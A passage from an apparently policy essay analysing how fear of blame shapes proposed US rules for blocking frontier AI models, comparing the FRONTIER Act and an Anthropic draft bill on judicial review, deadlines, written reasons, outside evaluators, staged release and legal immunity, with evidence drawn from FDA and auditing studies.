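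A duty of care would put the blame for a disaster on the developer, and a government with the power to block models would be blamed for blocking a safe one. The negotiators mainly disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. This choice also affects who gets blamed, because if a model did harm after government experts had tested it, the developer could say the experts had found nothing wrong.

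Anthropic's draft would move the final decision to a judge. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The draft would also stop other federal departments from suspending a model under the framework. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it had just lost two models for 18 days to an order that no judge had reviewed. An earlier Anthropic proposal set a lower threshold, letting governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

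Judges are in some ways well suited to bear the blame. Federal judges serve for life, so they don't need to please a future employer, and they have to give reasons for their rulings. But few judges can assess a test of an AI model's hacking ability. Requiring both the department and the judge to agree before a model is taken off the market would also leave more harmful models available. In the earlier example, each reviewer passed 90% of good models and 20% of harmful ones. If the department and the judge were equally accurate and erred independently, they would wrongly block only 1% of good models but leave 36% of harmful ones on the market.

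After a disaster, the department could say that the judge had rejected its case, or that it had never brought one because the standard was too high. The judge could say that the department had presented too little evidence. People might believe both and blame Congress, or blame Anthropic for proposing the standard. After a false refusal, the department and the judge would share the blame, and the department would probably get more of it for bringing the case.

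### Deadlines

A deadline stops an official from blocking a model by never deciding on it, but it may also lead to hasty approvals. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has aimed to decide most applications by set dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the two months before these dates. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

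FDA staff disputed some of the data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which would put their approvals near the deadline even if nobody rushed. But a later study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Its evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines interfered with discussion late in a review. The deadlines probably did some harm, but they also brought useful drugs to market sooner, and nobody has shown that patients would have been better off without them.

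The FRONTIER Act has stricter deadlines than the FDA's. If the FDA misses its date, the drug stays off the market, but if the commerce secretary misses the 45-day limit, the model returns to the market. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide, which could leave only five days to issue a final order. A secretary with inconclusive tests would have to declare the danger imminent or let the model return, because another preliminary order would require materially different facts.

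The limits protect developers from a temporary ban that never ends. But unless the secretary followed the first order with a final one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the first order. A ban as short as Fable's could therefore end without any judge considering whether the danger was real.

An approval requirement would need a deadline, or the official could avoid all blame for harm by never deciding. The law could let the official extend a review once by naming the test that was still missing. This would delay the developer but make an unjustified delay easier to spot.

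### Reasons in writing

If an agency doesn't explain a refusal, the public may hear only the developer's version. In a *BMJ* study, Lurie, Chahal, Sigelman and colleagues (2015) compared 61 FDA letters refusing drugs with what the companies told the public. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and overall their press releases included only 14% of the FDA's statements. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. These refusals would have been much easier to defend if the FDA had published its reasons.

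Publishing the reasons for a refusal also makes a bad refusal harder to defend, which is part of the purpose. But an honest explanation of why a model is dangerous might help people misuse it. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by letting the secretary redact published orders for security reasons, as long as the secretary describes and justifies each redaction. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

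However, the bill requires reasons only from a secretary who restricts a model. A secretary who ignored an evaluator's referral would not have to answer it or mention it in the twice-yearly report to Congress. This adds to the advantage of doing nothing. A simple fix would be to make the secretary sign a written answer to every referral, including those that lead to no action. If the experiment with the useless button is a guide, people would then judge inaction more like action. But a nervous secretary might block models on weak evidence to avoid signing a decision not to act.

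A second gap is that the secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has "published methods bearing on the finding". A secretary who published no methods would avoid this work, which might suit an administration that has kept its testing framework secret.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators bring expertise that a small agency lacks, but under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers would hire the organisations that judge them. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act calls for rules on conflicts of interest.

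Such rules may not be enough. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

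Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so spot checks would be less reliable for AI. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, which also limits how random an assignment could be. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against letting developers choose their own evaluators. Officials might prefer to let them choose, however, because an official who assigned an evaluator would share the blame for its mistakes.

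The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators one strong reason to be strict. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It would face no similar penalty for needless warnings. A cautious evaluator might therefore list every conceivable flaw so that it could later point to the right one. The secretary would then struggle to tell which warnings mattered. An evaluator that was more worried about losing its client would report few flaws.

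### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives an official an option between approval and refusal, and it can produce evidence that a laboratory test can't. GPT-5.6 had a staged release in June. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar releases, because the secretary could restrict a model for only certain people, uses or means of access.

Society should refuse the earlier model with a 25% risk because a full release would bring an expected loss of 25 and an expected gain of only 18.75. But suppose a limited release would expose half of all harmful models while doing negligible damage. If the official released the model to everyone only when no problem appeared, the expected loss would fall to 12.5 and the expected gain would stay at 18.75, making the release worthwhile.

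This works only if the early users find the problem. If they exposed one harmful model in ten, the expected loss would be 22.5, still more than the gain. Trusted companies may be good at finding accidental failures, but they have no reason to try to commit crimes with the model. A first month without incidents would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of criminal misuse. The method is also useless for models with open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

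Another danger is that a temporary stage becomes permanent. The FDA sometimes approves drugs early on condition that the company later confirms that they work. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that about a third of the drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials had at least one trial running late. An AI developer that already had its most profitable customers might be in no hurry to finish its tests either. The official might also like a limited release that never ended, because it would draw fewer complaints than a ban and carry less risk than full approval, even though the people excluded would miss out on the model's benefits.

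### Legal protection and longer terms

If fear of blame distorts decisions, one remedy is to protect people who follow the proper procedure. The best evidence comes from medicine. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there can. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So doctors seem to have ordered some care mainly to protect themselves. The effect was modest, and an AI official is more likely to fear a hostile hearing or dismissal than a lawsuit. Federal employees already have broad protection from personal lawsuits over their work, so a new immunity would probably change little for them.

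The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators by letting victims of a catastrophe sue them only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that had followed the bill's requirements and the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. An evaluator could still lose its licence, which would punish it but would not compensate victims.

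Longer terms of office are another way to protect officials from pressure, and they were associated with tougher regulation in Leaver's study of electricity prices. None of the available texts includes them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the bill's definitions establishes the under secretary who would write most of the rules. That line sets no fixed term and leaves the appointment to the commerce secretary. An under secretary who annoyed a powerful developer might soon lose the job. A fixed term would help, but it would also make an incompetent official harder to remove.

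Together, several of these protections could leave nobody in government answerable for a false approval. Suppose an evaluator follows every rule but misses a danger and so never alerts the secretary, and the model then contributes to 200 deaths. The evaluator is immune from lawsuits, and the secretary never made a decision. The developer can still be sued, because the bill gives it no immunity, but it will tell the court that a government-licensed evaluator found its safeguards adequate. An approval gate would at least require an official to sign off on the model's release.
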